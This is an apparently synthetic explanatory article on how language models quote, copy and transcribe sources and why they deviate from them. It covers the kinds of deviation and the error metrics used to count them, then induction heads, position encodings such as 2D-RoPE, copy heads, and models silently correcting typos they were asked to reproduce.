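# Training AI models to quote, copy and transcribe sources faithfully

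## What faithful reproduction of a source means

Much of what people use large language models for involves reproducing existing text, such as quoting an article, copying a column of figures into a program, transcribing a scanned letter or extracting a clause from a contract. Sometimes the copy differs from the original without any sign of the change. A faithful reproduction either matches the source text or shows the reader where it differs. The source text is whatever the model was given to quote, copy, transcribe or extract from.

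A clause from Article I of the US Constitution shows how a reproduction can go wrong. The National Archives' transcription, *The Constitution of the United States*, keeps the spelling of the original parchment. Here is the clause in four versions:

- verbatim: "The House of Representatives shall chuse their Speaker and other Officers"
- silently corrected: "The House of Representatives shall choose their Speaker and other Officers"
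- paraphrased inside quotation marks: "The House picks its own Speaker and officers"
- invented: "The Speaker shall be a Member of the House"

The verbatim version misleads nobody about the wording, though a reader unfamiliar with eighteenth-century spelling may blame the copyist for a typo. The corrected version keeps the legal meaning, but its reader will believe that the original has "choose" and will find nothing when searching it for that phrase. The paraphrase is a fair summary, but its reader will believe that the framers wrote "picks" and "its", and could base an argument about the singular on a word that isn't in the original. The reader of the invented sentence will believe in a legal requirement that does not exist, since the clause sets no qualifications for the Speaker.

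A paraphrase misleads readers when it is printed in quotation marks. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), a libel case about altered interview quotations, the U.S. Supreme Court held that readers generally take quotation marks to mean they are reading the speaker's own words and not an author's interpretation. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that presented a paraphrase this way. The reporter, Benj Edwards, had pasted a blog post into ChatGPT and, by his own account, got back a paraphrase of the blogger's words, which he printed as a quotation without checking it against the post. The site later fired him, as TheWrap reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026). Edwards called the words "paraphrased" and his editor called them "fabricated quotations", but under either description readers were given a quotation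 that the blogger never wrote.

### What quoting, copying, transcribing and extracting owe the source

A quotation should reproduce the source's exact words, attribute them correctly, and include enough context to preserve their meaning. The Supreme Court observed in Masson that even an exact quotation can distort meaning when it appears out of context.

Copying data or code from one place to another requires stricter accuracy in every character, with less concern for how the text reads. A server rejects an access key with one wrong letter. In the programming language Python, the spaces at the start of a line are part of the program, so a copy that a person would call perfect may not run.

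The National Archives' *Transcription Tips*, written for volunteers who type up historical records, is a good published standard for transcription. Volunteers type each word as it stands, including misspellings, and keep the punctuation even where it is wrong. They need not match line breaks or hyphenation. They put any corrections in tags, comments or brackets, and type "[illegible]" for a word they can't read. The Archives also tells them to use context. In a letter from 1789, the old long s looks like an f, so "house" seems to read "houfe", and the volunteer should recognize the letter as an s and type it that way. Volunteers can therefore use context to work out which letter is on the page, but not to decide which letter ought to be there. Much of the trouble with machine transcription comes from the difficulty of separating these two uses of context.

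The line-break rule also gives "verbatim" a practical meaning. A verbatim copy matches the source text character for character, apart from differences declared in advance.

An extract must also begin and end in the right places and keep any context that its meaning depends on. One of the disputes in the Masson case concerned omitted context. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had told the journalist Janet Malcolm, on tape, how a superior urged him to keep quiet about his dismissal. The superior said that silence was the honourable thing, and that the archive might bring Masson back in a few years if he kept quiet. "Well, he had the wrong man," Masson concluded. The published quotation left out the hint about bringing him back, so his conclusion directly followed the appeal to honour. Masson argued that the line had been about something quite different.

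### Kinds of deviation

A deviation is any difference between the source text and its reproduction, whether or not the copyist marked it. Two clauses from an imaginary lease can illustrate the different kinds. Clause 4 reads "The tenant may not sublet the premises." Clause 11 reads "The tenant may not paint the walls without the landlord's written consent."

| Kind | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
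| Substitution | Other words, figures or characters replace those in the source | "The tenant may not sell the premises." |
| Omission | Part of the source drops out | "The tenant may sublet the premises." |
| Insertion | Text appears that has no counterpart in the source | "The tenant may not sublet or share the premises." |
| Normalisation | Spelling, punctuation or capitals move to a standard form | "chuse" becomes "choose" |
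| Splicing | Separate passages run together as if they were one | "The tenant may not sublet the premises without the landlord's written consent." |
| Wrong attribution | Real words carry the wrong speaker, document or page | Clause 4, quoted as clause 11 |
| Fabrication | A whole quotation has no basis in the source | "The tenant may sublet for up to six months." |

The spliced sentence consists entirely of phrases copied word for word from the lease, but it implies that a tenant may sublet with written consent, which the lease never allows.

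Normalisation is strictly a kind of substitution, but it has its own row because it looks helpful. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, give the example of a page containing the typo "prbolem", which a model will often transcribe as "problem". This is silent correction, in which the expected text replaces the written text without the reader being told.

Several kinds of error can occur in a single job. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, ran 17 openly available systems on 175 scanned pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. They found that systems built on language models dropped passages, corrected spellings, added names to lists of people, and replaced personal names and countries with others. In most of the replacements they show, the original text was legible. Historians and human rights investigators use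 these papers to identify victims, so an extra name in a list is a serious error.

Wrong attribution is harder to notice, because the quoted words are genuine. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test of how well models check legal citations, includes real quotations from court opinions paired with the wrong page. When OpenAI's GPT-5 (a 2025 model) wrongly approved a hard case that contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time.

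How bad a deviation is, whatever its kind, depends on whether it changes the meaning of the source, which makes it a material alteration, and whether it is flagged to the reader with a mark or note at the spot. Libel law uses a similar test of meaning. In Masson, the Court refused to treat every altered quotation as a knowing falsehood and required a material change in the meaning conveyed, which it found in five of the six passages before it. But the Court was lenient because of the conditions of interviewing: people ramble, and reporters work from notes, turn speech into print and supply the punctuation. A model with a written source text in its input faces none of these conditions, so the Court's reasoning offers little support for an unflagged change there, even a harmless one.

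### Whether the citation supports the claim, and whether the claim is true

Verbatim accuracy is how closely a copy matches the wording of its source. People often confuse it with truth and with citation support, which is whether the cited work backs up the statement attached to it. A passage can have one of these properties without the others. Someone who corrects a wrong date while quoting an old letter misquotes the letter, even though the new date is right. A word-perfect quotation from a 1940s cigarette advertisement may be entirely false. A writer can also quote a study of Twitter exactly, then cite it for a claim about all social media that the study doesn't support.

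The Court in Masson similarly distinguished whether a statement is true from whether the person quoted said it. Malcolm's article attributed to Masson the prediction that analysts would one day call him the greatest analyst who ever lived, after Freud. A report that he had made this boast could injure him regardless of how great an analyst he was.

The term "quotation error" can mislead in the research literature, because it covers citations that contain no quoted words. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an inconsistency between cited information and its original source, a usage the paper traces to medical studies of the 1980s. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2015 review of the medical literature put the total quotation error rate at 25.4%. That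 figure counts citations that fail to support the citing author's statement, whether or not they quote the source. Some of the nine error types that Liu and colleagues distinguish, including wrong numbers, wrong names and reversed meanings, can also occur inside quotation marks. But a rate of unsupported citations is not evidence of how often people or models alter the wording of quotations.

### How a language model produces a copy

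A language model ordinarily writes in tokens, which are chunks of text with numerical labels, and has no operation for duplicating a passage's stored characters as a word processor does. Anthropic's lesson *Tokens* splits "The tokenizer rocks." into 20 tokens at one per character, 4 at one per word, and 5 under the usual compromise, which breaks a rare word like "tokenizer" into pieces. For Claude, Anthropic's model family, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

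The model writes by next-token prediction. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software selects one, appends it, and the cycle starts again. If $c$ stands for the input, including the source text, then the probability of producing a particular copy $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid c, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}).$$

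So the model predicts each token of a quotation afresh. The source text in $c$ raises the probability of "chuse", while the model's language prior, its learned expectation of which words are likely regardless of the source, raises the probability of "choose". Usually both favour the same token, and the model copies it correctly.

The context window is the text a model can refer to while it writes. If a source is in the window, the model can copy from it. Otherwise, the model has only what it retained from training, and any "quotation" is at best a recollection. Retrieval-grounded generation, also called RAG, fetches relevant passages when a question arrives and places them in the window. This makes exact quotation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the model still reproduces the passages by predicting one token at a time.

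A language model needs additional components to transcribe scans. Lee and colleagues describe the typical vision-language model as an image encoder joined to a language model by a connector, which converts image features into a form the language model can use. The model's transcription of a page is therefore also a prediction, with the image as part of the input.

### Exact match, edit distance and error rates

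The simplest measure is exact match, which equals 1 if the reproduction $p$ is identical to the source text $r$ and 0 otherwise. Exact match is hard to achieve on long texts. At 3.5 characters per token, a page of 3,000 characters is about 860 tokens. If each token were correct with probability 0.999, independently of the rest (a simplification), the whole page would be correct only 42% of the time. At 0.9999, it would be correct 92% of the time.

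Exact match also ignores how close a failed copy came. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example from text memorised in training, not from a source in the input. Llama 2 70B, an older model, had a 0.0007 probability of exactly continuing a passage printed in Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, but a 0.41 probability of continuing it with at most five edits. The differences were in punctuation.

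Counting such edits gives the edit distance $d(r,p)$: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns $r$ into $p$. A program computes it by filling in a grid, where $d_{i,j}$ is the distance between the first $i$ characters of $r$ and the first $j$ of $p$:

$$d_{i,j} = \min\left(d_{i-1,j}+1,\;\; d_{i,j-1}+1,\;\; d_{i-1,j-1}+[r_i \neq p_j]\right)$$

with $d_{i,0}=i$ and $d_{0,j}=j$. The bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they agree. Dividing by the length of the source text gives the character error rate, and the same count over words gives the word error rate:

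$$\text{CER} = \frac{d(r,p)}{\text{characters in } r} \qquad \text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{\text{words in } r}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words. Either rate can exceed 100% if the model adds enough text.

Both rates depend on what the evaluators change in the text before counting. Gardella and colleagues preserve case, punctuation and line breaks. Lee and colleagues flatten the text and remove special characters, which could hide a lost minus sign, depending on which characters they remove. Scores from different papers can't be compared without checking how each paper prepared the text.

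Suppose a copy of a 3,000-character page from a lease drops the "not" from clause 4, "The tenant may not sublet the premises." The edit distance is 4 (three letters and a space), so the character error rate is 4/3,000, or about 0.13%. A second copy keeps the "not" but changes "labour" to "labor" in four places. It also has 4 deletions and gets the same score, although the first copy reverses the tenant's obligation and the second only has American spelling. Counting errors by word is worse, because the missing "not" is one error and the spelling changes are four. On a page of about 500 words, the harmless copy has an error rate of 0.8% and the dangerous one 0.2%.

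Changing the denominator doesn't fix this, because the formulas give every edit the same weight. The rates are still useful for catching large failures such as missing paragraphs, but a low rate is weak evidence of fidelity. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode, had the lowest median character error rate on the Uruguayan pages, 1.72%, yet the model corrected one misspelling and preserved another. Gardella and colleagues propose marking the names, dates and identifiers in each document beforehand and scoring those separately. This would catch an invented name, but it would miss errors involving "not" unless someone marked that word too.

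## How language models copy text and why they lose their place

To copy a passage, a model has to take each token from the right spot in the source and then move forward exactly one token. An ordinary language model has no built-in counter for this, so it learns some way of finding the spot during training. The method researchers have studied most closely works well until the source repeats itself.

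### Attention and induction heads

Nearly all large language models are Transformers, a type of neural network that represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Information passes between tokens through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and a head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from every token's vector. To update token $i$, the head compares $q_i$ with the keys of all tokens up to that point, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

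$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

If one weight is close to 1, the head retrieves information almost entirely from a single earlier token. Training determines what the queries and keys encode, and therefore which token the head retrieves from.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described a pair of heads that copies. Suppose a model is copying the access code K7M2, with one token per character, and has written the first two characters after an arrow:

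| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | K | 7 | M | 2 | → | K | 7 |
| Added by the first head | | K | 7 | M | 2 | → | K |

At each position, the first head attends to the previous token and adds that token's identity to the current position's vector. Position 3 now encodes "M, preceded by 7". The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. At position 7, its query encodes the current token, 7, which matches keys that encode "preceded by 7". Only position 3 matches, so the head attends there and raises the probability that M comes next. Once M is at position 8, the same process makes the head attend to position 4, and the model writes 2.

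The mechanism needs two layers because the token to be fetched (here the M in the source) and the token that should trigger the fetch (the second 7) initially have no information in common, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The first head has to supply this shared information.

An induction head's rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so a model can copy a random password. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again, where knowing English doesn't help. They studied 34 Transformers and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times to see what got worse. They rated their evidence as causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones. They mainly wanted to understand how models learn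 from examples in a prompt, of which copying is the simplest case.

There is now some causal evidence from larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that blocking this attention pattern in 1% of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B made the models worse at recognising patterns in a prompt. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers, but still works by matching a repeated stretch and retrieving what followed.

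### Copying by context and copying by position

An induction head copies by context. It finds an earlier stretch of text that resembles the latest output and copies the token that followed it. A model could instead copy by position, using the $k$-th token of the source as the $k$-th token of the copy, as someone does when typing out a letter with a finger under the current word.

Copying by context can fail when a stretch of text occurs twice. If the code is K7M7Q, then after the model has written K7, the positions holding M and Q in the source both encode "preceded by 7". If the model copies Q, it writes K7Q and omits the M and the second 7. Matching the last two tokens instead of one would fix this, because "K7" occurs only once in the source, but a longer repetition would cause the same problem again.

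The same can happen in prose. In the imaginary lease from the previous section, clauses 4 and 11 both begin "The tenant may not". A copier that matches the last four words will find two continuations, "sublet" and "paint". If it picks "paint" while copying clause 4, it will continue through the rest of clause 11 and into clause 12, leaving out the ban on subletting and clauses 5 to 10. The result would still read like a lease. Copying by position avoids this problem because repeated wording doesn't change a token's position.

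Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, worked out how far matching can go. They constructed a two-layer Transformer that looks up the last $n$ tokens (an n-gram) in the source and outputs the next one. It copies perfectly if no n-gram occurs twice, so its error rate is at most the probability of a repeat. For a source of $L$ tokens drawn at random from an alphabet of $D$, that probability is below

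$$\frac{L^2}{D^{\,n}}.$$

With 300 random letters and $n = 5$, the bound is about 0.8%. With $n = 3$, it exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. Real documents are much less favourable than random letters because contracts, tables and programs routinely repeat stretches far longer than five tokens.

The construction shows only what a Transformer could do. To see what one does after training, Jelassi and colleagues trained a model of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. They then tested it on strings with a planted duplicate stretch, usually followed by a different letter than the first occurrence. Accuracy hardly changed for duplicates of up to four tokens and began to fall at five. A simple program that looks up five-letter stretches had matching accuracy, which is good evidence that the model had learned something similar.

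The training data affects which method a model learns. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) reports an experiment that varied how often n-grams repeated in the training text. The model trained on the least repetitive text did well on similar text and badly on repetitive text. Once three preceding tokens matched, models trained on text with few repeats favoured the matching content over the correct position.

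Whatever method a model uses to copy, it must still have access to the source. A Transformer keeps keys and values for every token in the context window. State-space models such as Mamba save memory by compressing everything they have read into a state of fixed size. Jelassi and colleagues proved that such a model can't reliably copy random strings that contain more information than the state can hold. In practice, state-space models copied worse even when the state should have been large enough. On ordinary web text, a Transformer with 410 million parameters copied far better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) finds a similar gap on a newer synthetic task.

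When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words of the web text, both kinds of model copied it less accurately, and the largest Mamba model copied no 300-token string correctly. Predictable wording evidently accounts for part of the models' accuracy on normal prose. The tendency to produce expected words also causes errors when the source contains something unexpected.

### Copy tests on frontier models

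If current models rely partly on context to copy text, they should do worst on repetitive text. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in June 2026 on five leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus.

In the binary copy task, models had to repeat a string made of only two symbols. Some strings were built by repeatedly joining two copies of the string so far with a random symbol between them, so long stretches recur with small differences in what follows them. Others were random sequences with 95% of one symbol and 5% of the other. The strings were 128 to about 4,000 symbols long, far less than the models' context windows can hold.

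The Python list task was closer to everyday work. The model received 200 to 500 comma-separated readings from a simulated sensor and had to return them as a Python list. The readings followed periodic signals such as a sine wave or a pulse train, rounded to two decimals, with a cycle of 2 to 10 values. Because the cycle repeats exactly, a model that has lost its place will often still write the right next number. But it can stop too early or too late, which the exact-match score counts as a failure.

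All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings. Every model's accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. The graders compared only the numbers in the lists, so a stray space or code fence did not count as an error, and every failure was a wrong answer rather than a connection error. Each length band had 50 strings, so an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

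In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues varied repetition while keeping the length at 1,000 symbols. They filled each string by repeating a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols, then flipped each symbol with probability $p$. The share of blocks of length $m$ that survive intact is $(1-p)^m$, so flipping 2% of symbols leaves 82% of 10-symbol blocks intact, and flipping 10% leaves 35%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus all copied less accurately as more blocks survived. Copying by context predicts that noisier strings will be easier to copy, because each flip makes its surroundings more distinctive.

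The tests are weak evidence of how often models misquote newspaper articles, because Wen and colleagues chose repetitive strings of two symbols, which are unlike most prose. The closest practical equivalents are long lists of constants in code, which models also fail to copy correctly. Gemini ran at its low thinking level, and DeepSeek and Qwen ran with thinking switched off, so the results don't show what these models could do with time to work through the string in sections. The experiment also didn't cover models released after June 2026.

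### Why copying by position is hard to learn

Copying by position seems so natural that it is surprising models don't simply learn it. The difficulty lies in how Transformers represent position. Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

$$(R_i\, q) \cdot (R_j\, k) = q \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k),$$

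so the match depends on the distance between two tokens and not on where they stand in the document. This makes it easy to learn a rule like "attend to the previous token".

When a model copies a whole string, the distance it has to look back depends on the string's length. If a separator of $b$ tokens follows a string of $n$ tokens, the next source token is always $n + b - 1$ places behind the last token written. With a three-token separator, that is 102 places for a 100-token string and 502 for a 500-token string. The head has to compute the string's length before it can attend to the right place.

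Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer Transformer whose position encoding depends only on distance, as RoPE's does, can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. Two layers are enough, because the first can compute each token's position relative to the markers around the string and the second can use that to align the copy with the source. Their two-layer construction handles lengths up to the order of $\rho^2/\log\rho$, where $\rho$ limits the size of the model's weights. Frontier models have many more than two layers, so their copying failures probably come from what they learn in training rather than from what the architecture can express.

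In a further experiment, small models trained on evenly random strings of up to 100 symbols copied similar strings perfectly but did poorly on lopsided ones, as expected if they copied by context. Models trained on lopsided strings copied every kind of string almost perfectly up to length 100, but with standard position encodings they still failed on longer strings.

Attention maps, which plot how much weight each token gives to every earlier one, suggest why copying goes wrong. Wen and colleagues examined a two-layer RoPE model on a 100-symbol string that it had copied wrongly. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the string, which a model could use to work out position. Other attention formed the diagonal lines typical of induction heads. In the last layer, the model attended to the correct source positions, but also to wrong positions nearby, at regular intervals.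 On strings longer than any in training, the attention to the markers became broken and irregular.

The model had therefore learned a mixture of the two methods. The positional part worked only at familiar lengths, and the matching part became ambiguous when the string repeated itself. These weaknesses fit the two trends in the frontier models, but it is still a conjecture that GPT-5.5 copies in the same way as a network with three attention heads. Wen and colleagues also note that no full theory yet explains why deeper RoPE models fail.

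Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to copy the lopsided binary strings, but it still failed. Their own RoPE models, fine-tuned on the same data, reached nearly 100% accuracy at the training length, but their accuracy collapsed at twice that length.

### Giving each token a row and a column

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues propose numbering tokens in two dimensions. Their encoding, 2D-RoPE, starts a new row at every line break and restarts the column count at zero. Half of each query and key rotates according to the row, and the other half according to the column. If the source string is on one line and the copy on the next, the source token is always one row up and a fixed number of columns across, however long the string is. One layer is now enough, and an attention head can find the right token by position alone.

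In small models trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, a one-layer 2D-RoPE model perfectly copied strings 1,000 times the training length, and a 12-layer model perfectly copied strings 100 times that length. Wen and colleagues then pretrained ordinary language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on web text. They fine-tuned these models on 200,000 copying examples with strings of at most about 1,000 tokens. The hybrid in the table alternates layers of each type.

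| 1.4-billion-parameter model | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | Common-sense benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.9% |
| Hybrid | 100% | 73.6% | 3.6% | 0% | 47.2% |
| 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% | 46.8% |

The copying scores are for lopsided binary strings, the type used in fine-tuning. The benchmark scores suggest that the change did not harm the model's general abilities, at least at this size. Wen and colleagues also report that a fine-tuned 2D-RoPE model beat all the frontier models on the Python lists, but the comparison is uneven because the 2D-RoPE model had trained on such lists and the frontier models had only a prompt.

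The method depends on line breaks. When the experimenters separated source and copy with an asterisk instead, most of the advantage disappeared. A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE, which learns where rows should begin, recovered it. Each test string also occupied a single line, so the source was always in the row above the copy. On a 40-line page, the distance in rows between a line and its copy depends on the number of lines, so the original problem recurs at the level of rows. A quotation taken from the middle of a paragraph wouldn't line up by column either, unless the model could work out the offset.

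### How small error rates compound

Even a model that rarely loses its place can fail on a long text, as the example of the 3,000-character page showed. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the probability that token $k$ is wrong, given that everything before it is right. The probability of a perfect copy of $T$ tokens is the product of all the terms $1-\varepsilon_k$, and if the risk is the same at every token, this becomes

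$$P(\text{perfect copy}) = (1-\varepsilon)^T \approx e^{-\varepsilon T}.$$

| Error rate per token | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 61% | 0.7% | about 0% |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.00001 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

At the 3.5 characters per token used earlier, 5,000 tokens is about six pages. A model that gets 9,999 tokens in 10,000 right will make at least one error in roughly four out of ten six-page copies. To copy six pages perfectly 99% of the time, it would need an error rate of about two tokens in a million.

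The formula assumes independent errors at a constant rate, but real copying errors are more likely at difficult spots, such as a repeated phrase or an unusual name. Risk also differs between documents, so an average error rate is a poor guide to any particular one. If a 5,000-token document has one spot where the model has a 50% chance of error and no risk anywhere else, the average error rate is still 0.0001, but the chance of a perfect copy is 50% instead of 61%. Differences between documents raise the share of perfect copies. If half of all documents carry no risk and the rest have an error rate of 0.0002, about 68% of copies will be perfect.

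The error rate can also rise with length. The 1.4-billion-parameter RoPE model in the table above copied 99.6% of strings correctly at 1K. At a constant error rate, it would have copied about 99.2% correctly at 2K, but it copied only 26.8%. The model's method stopped working beyond the lengths it was fine-tuned on, so a good score on short passages is weak evidence that a model can copy long ones.

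A copy can't be perfect once it contains a mistake, but the amount of damage depends greatly on what happens next. A wrong letter may affect one word, whereas a jump to the wrong clause can remove a page. If the software always selects the most probable token, as it does at a temperature of zero, errors occur wherever the model ranks a wrong token above the right one, rather than at random. A second attempt will therefore tend to repeat the mistake.

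### Pointer networks and copy heads

Changing the position encoding helps a model find the right token, while other work changes how the model outputs that token. In 2015 Vinyals and colleagues introduced pointer networks, which select a position in the input instead of choosing from a fixed vocabulary. Others soon built models that could either generate a word or point to one in the input, which was especially useful for rare names. The idea became less popular when Transformers arrived, because attention could already retrieve any earlier token.

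Godey and Artzi revived it in October 2026 in *Copy-Paste Language Models*. They argue that retrieval is only one of two steps in copying. After attention has fetched a token, an ordinary model must still produce it through its output layer, which scores tens of thousands of vocabulary entries from one much shorter vector. During training, the correction signal passes back through the same layer, and in their smallest models it lost over 99% of its strength there.

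Their design adds a copy head beside the normal output layer. At step $t$, the copy head gives each earlier position $\tau$ a weight $\alpha_t(\tau)$, using queries and keys as in attention. The probability of copying token $v$ is the total weight on all positions where $v$ occurs:

$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t \,:\, x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

A gate then mixes this with the ordinary prediction $p_{\text{LM}}$:

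$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\, p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t\, p_{\text{copy}}(v), \qquad \lambda_t = c_t\,(1-s_t)$$

$c_t$ is the probability that the output layer gives to a special copy token, which never appears in the text and is used only to open the gate. $s_t$ is the weight that the copy head places on a "sink", a dummy position that closes the gate when nothing in the context is worth copying. The model learns when to open the gate from next-token prediction alone, without labels showing which tokens to copy.

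In the constitutional clause from the previous section, the gate $\lambda_t$ affects whether the model is more likely to write "chuse", as in the source, or "choose". Suppose each word is one token, the ordinary prediction gives "choose" 0.7 and "chuse" 0.2, and the copy head gives "chuse" 0.95. With $\lambda_t = 0.8$, the probability of "chuse" is $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.80$, and that of "choose" is 0.14. With $\lambda_t = 0.1$, "chuse" gets only about 0.28 and "choose" gets 0.63. A copy head therefore makes an exact copy easier to produce, but the model can still correct the spelling when $\lambda_t$ is small. The copy head can point to the wrong occurrence of a repeated phrase, because it too finds positions by comparing queries with keys.

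Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the copy head. In the largest model, the head added 0.5% to the parameters and about 3% to the computation. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points on documents unlike the training data. The average score on seven standard benchmarks rose from 62.5% to 63.1% in the version with full attention. After fine-tuning on instructions, its average on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests rose from 24.2% to 26.4%.

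The gains were largest in models whose attention covers only the most recent 256 tokens. Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in filler text of up to 64,000 tokens and asked the models to retrieve it. The copy head, which can access tokens outside the window, raised these models' accuracy from 14.3% to 99.4%. In models with full attention, accuracy rose only from 49.7% to 54.8%.

Godey and Artzi also tested copying on synthetic sequences. When each sequence repeated a single symbol from a vocabulary of 512,000, an ordinary model of 135 million parameters reached only 34% accuracy, while models with a copy head solved the task at every vocabulary size. Another test used a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. With full attention, the models with a copy head predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length, while the ordinary models got worse as the sequence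 grew. The copy-head models also had fewer induction heads (4, compared with 13 to 15, on short sequences), so the copy head apparently did some of the copying that induction heads do in ordinary models. But random tokens contain few repeated stretches that could cause a false match, and no misspellings that a model might correct. Godey and Artzi also measured perplexity, retrieval and benchmark scores, but did not test whether the copy head makes quotations from real documents more accurate.

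## Why models correct what they were asked to transcribe

A model can keep its place in a source and still write the wrong word, because its language prior makes the usual version more likely than the unusual one in the source. Researchers first measured this conflict with typed text, where the model has access to every character of the source.

### Repeating a sentence with a typo in it

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One of them, Resisting Correction, has 7,344 prompts. Each contains an instruction to repeat the input, a few ordinary sentences repeated exactly, and then a sentence with something odd in it, such as a typo or one changed word in a famous quotation. One such sentence is "We suspect that larger language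 models will follow prios over directions." The prompt includes the start of the copy, up to "follow", and the evaluators check whether the model gives "prios" or "priors" the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

Small models usually chose the misspelling, which was the correct answer, and larger models chose it less often. Some model series recovered at the largest sizes, but only DeepMind's Chinchilla series scored higher at its largest size than at its smallest. The decline was steeper in two series that OpenAI and Anthropic had fine-tuned to be helpful assistants, although such training should make a model better at following an instruction to repeat text. GPT-4 also corrected the spelling in an example from McKenzie and colleagues.

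Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the task on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters:

| Resisting Correction, accuracy | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| With one solved example added | 95.2% | 90.9% | 96.6% | 98.4% |

The original prompt demonstrates copying only on normal sentences, so its examples fit both repeating the input and writing the most likely sentence. The added example keeps an oddity from the input, which rules out writing the most likely sentence. Adding this example cut the largest model's failures from 17.3% to 1.6%, so much of the problem was ambiguity about the task rather than an inability to copy.

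Models had more trouble departing from familiar quotations than leaving misspellings uncorrected. In Memo Trap, another winning task, the model has to give a well-known saying a new ending, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". The largest PaLM model scored 40.2%, worse than guessing, and GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model. The task asks for a variation rather than a copy, but the same tendency to produce the familiar wording would affect a model quoting a parody or a misremembered proverb.

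Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, found the same trouble with other common sequences. Models told to write the alphabet with a letter missing tended to put the letter back once they had written enough of it. Douglas and colleagues treat the model's output as a compromise between two distributions over the next token $t$:

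$$p_M(t) \;\propto\; p_C(t)^{\gamma}\; p_L(t)^{1-\gamma}$$

Here $p_C$ depends on the whole prompt, including the instruction, while $p_L$ continues the recent text. The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Suppose $p_C$ gives odds of 19 to 1 for "prios" over "priors", and $p_L$ gives odds of 999 to 1 for "priors". With $\gamma = 0.9$, the combined odds are about 7 to 1 for the faithful copy. With $\gamma = 0.7$ they are almost even, so a more extreme $p_L$ would make the correction more likely than the copy, even though most of the weight is still on $p_C$.

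The formula also suggests fixing this by running the model with and without the instruction and exaggerating the difference between the two outputs. This improved results in 41 of 44 combinations of model and task, but the models tested, such as GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, are now old.

Correcting typos helps a model with most tasks. A model that can't recover the meaning of a misspelled question will answer it badly, and *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies neurons and attention heads that help models handle typos. But a copying task requires the model to keep the misspelling as well as the meaning.

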